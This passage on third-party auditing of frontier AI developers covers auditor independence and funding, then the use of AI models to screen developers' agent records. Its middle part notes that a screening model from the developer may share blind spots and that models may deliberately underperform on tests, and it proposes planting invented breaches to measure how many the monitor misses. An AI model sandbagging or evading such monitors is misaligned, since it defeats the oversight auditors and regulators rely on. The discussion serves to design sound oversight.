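Many past failures support the objection that audits turn into a formality. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounting scandals their auditors failed to prevent. They see a particular danger when an auditor gets most of its income from a few large clients. In financial auditing, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client. A firm with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to stay under 15% and at least eleven to stay under 10%. Too few frontier developers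 may be willing to hire the same firm, so it would need other kinds of work as well.

Gujarat's experience partly answers this. Its regulator hardly used the old audit reports because it knew they were unreliable, but the reports became informative once the incentives changed. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a fund that a regulator runs and developers pay into. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies.

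Self-certification has a poor record. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. A weak outside audit can be worse than none if it makes people stop asking questions, but developers won't necessarily be more careful without one.

### Auditors that use the developer's model

Auditors will probably need AI themselves, because a developer produces far more records than people can read. Suppose its agents produce a million records a year, and 100 of them show a serious breach of the rules. An auditor who reads 1,000 records at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing a breach. A model could screen all the records and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

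The developer's own model would be the most convenient choice, because it may be among the most capable available and confidential records wouldn't have to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show an auditor directly, though they don't say whose model should do it.

Using the developer's model to screen the records would weaken the check. If training left the model unable to recognise a certain kind of breach, the agents might commit that breach and the screening model might miss it. In the BELLS-O tests, filters from the same model family seemed to share some of their mistakes. The developer also controls which version of the model the auditor gets and what instructions the model receives. Some models may also deliberately do badly on a test, which would be especially hard to notice if the auditor had no other way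 to read the records.

An open-weight model from another company would avoid some of these problems. The auditor could run it on the developer's premises, so the records would stay there. It might be less capable than the developer's best model, but as with the outsider's weaker test, that could be an acceptable drawback. A competitor's closed model might be more capable, but few developers would want to send it their internal records.

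Auditors can also test the screening model, whoever made it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for keeping inspectors honest by secretly changing what they inspect and seeing whether they report the change. An auditor could hide 100 invented breaches among the million records. If the model flags only 60, it probably misses about 40% of similar real ones. The invented breaches must look realistic, and the developer must not know which they are. The developer's model could then do most of the reading, as long as someone the developer doesn't choose or pay plants the breaches and counts the misses.
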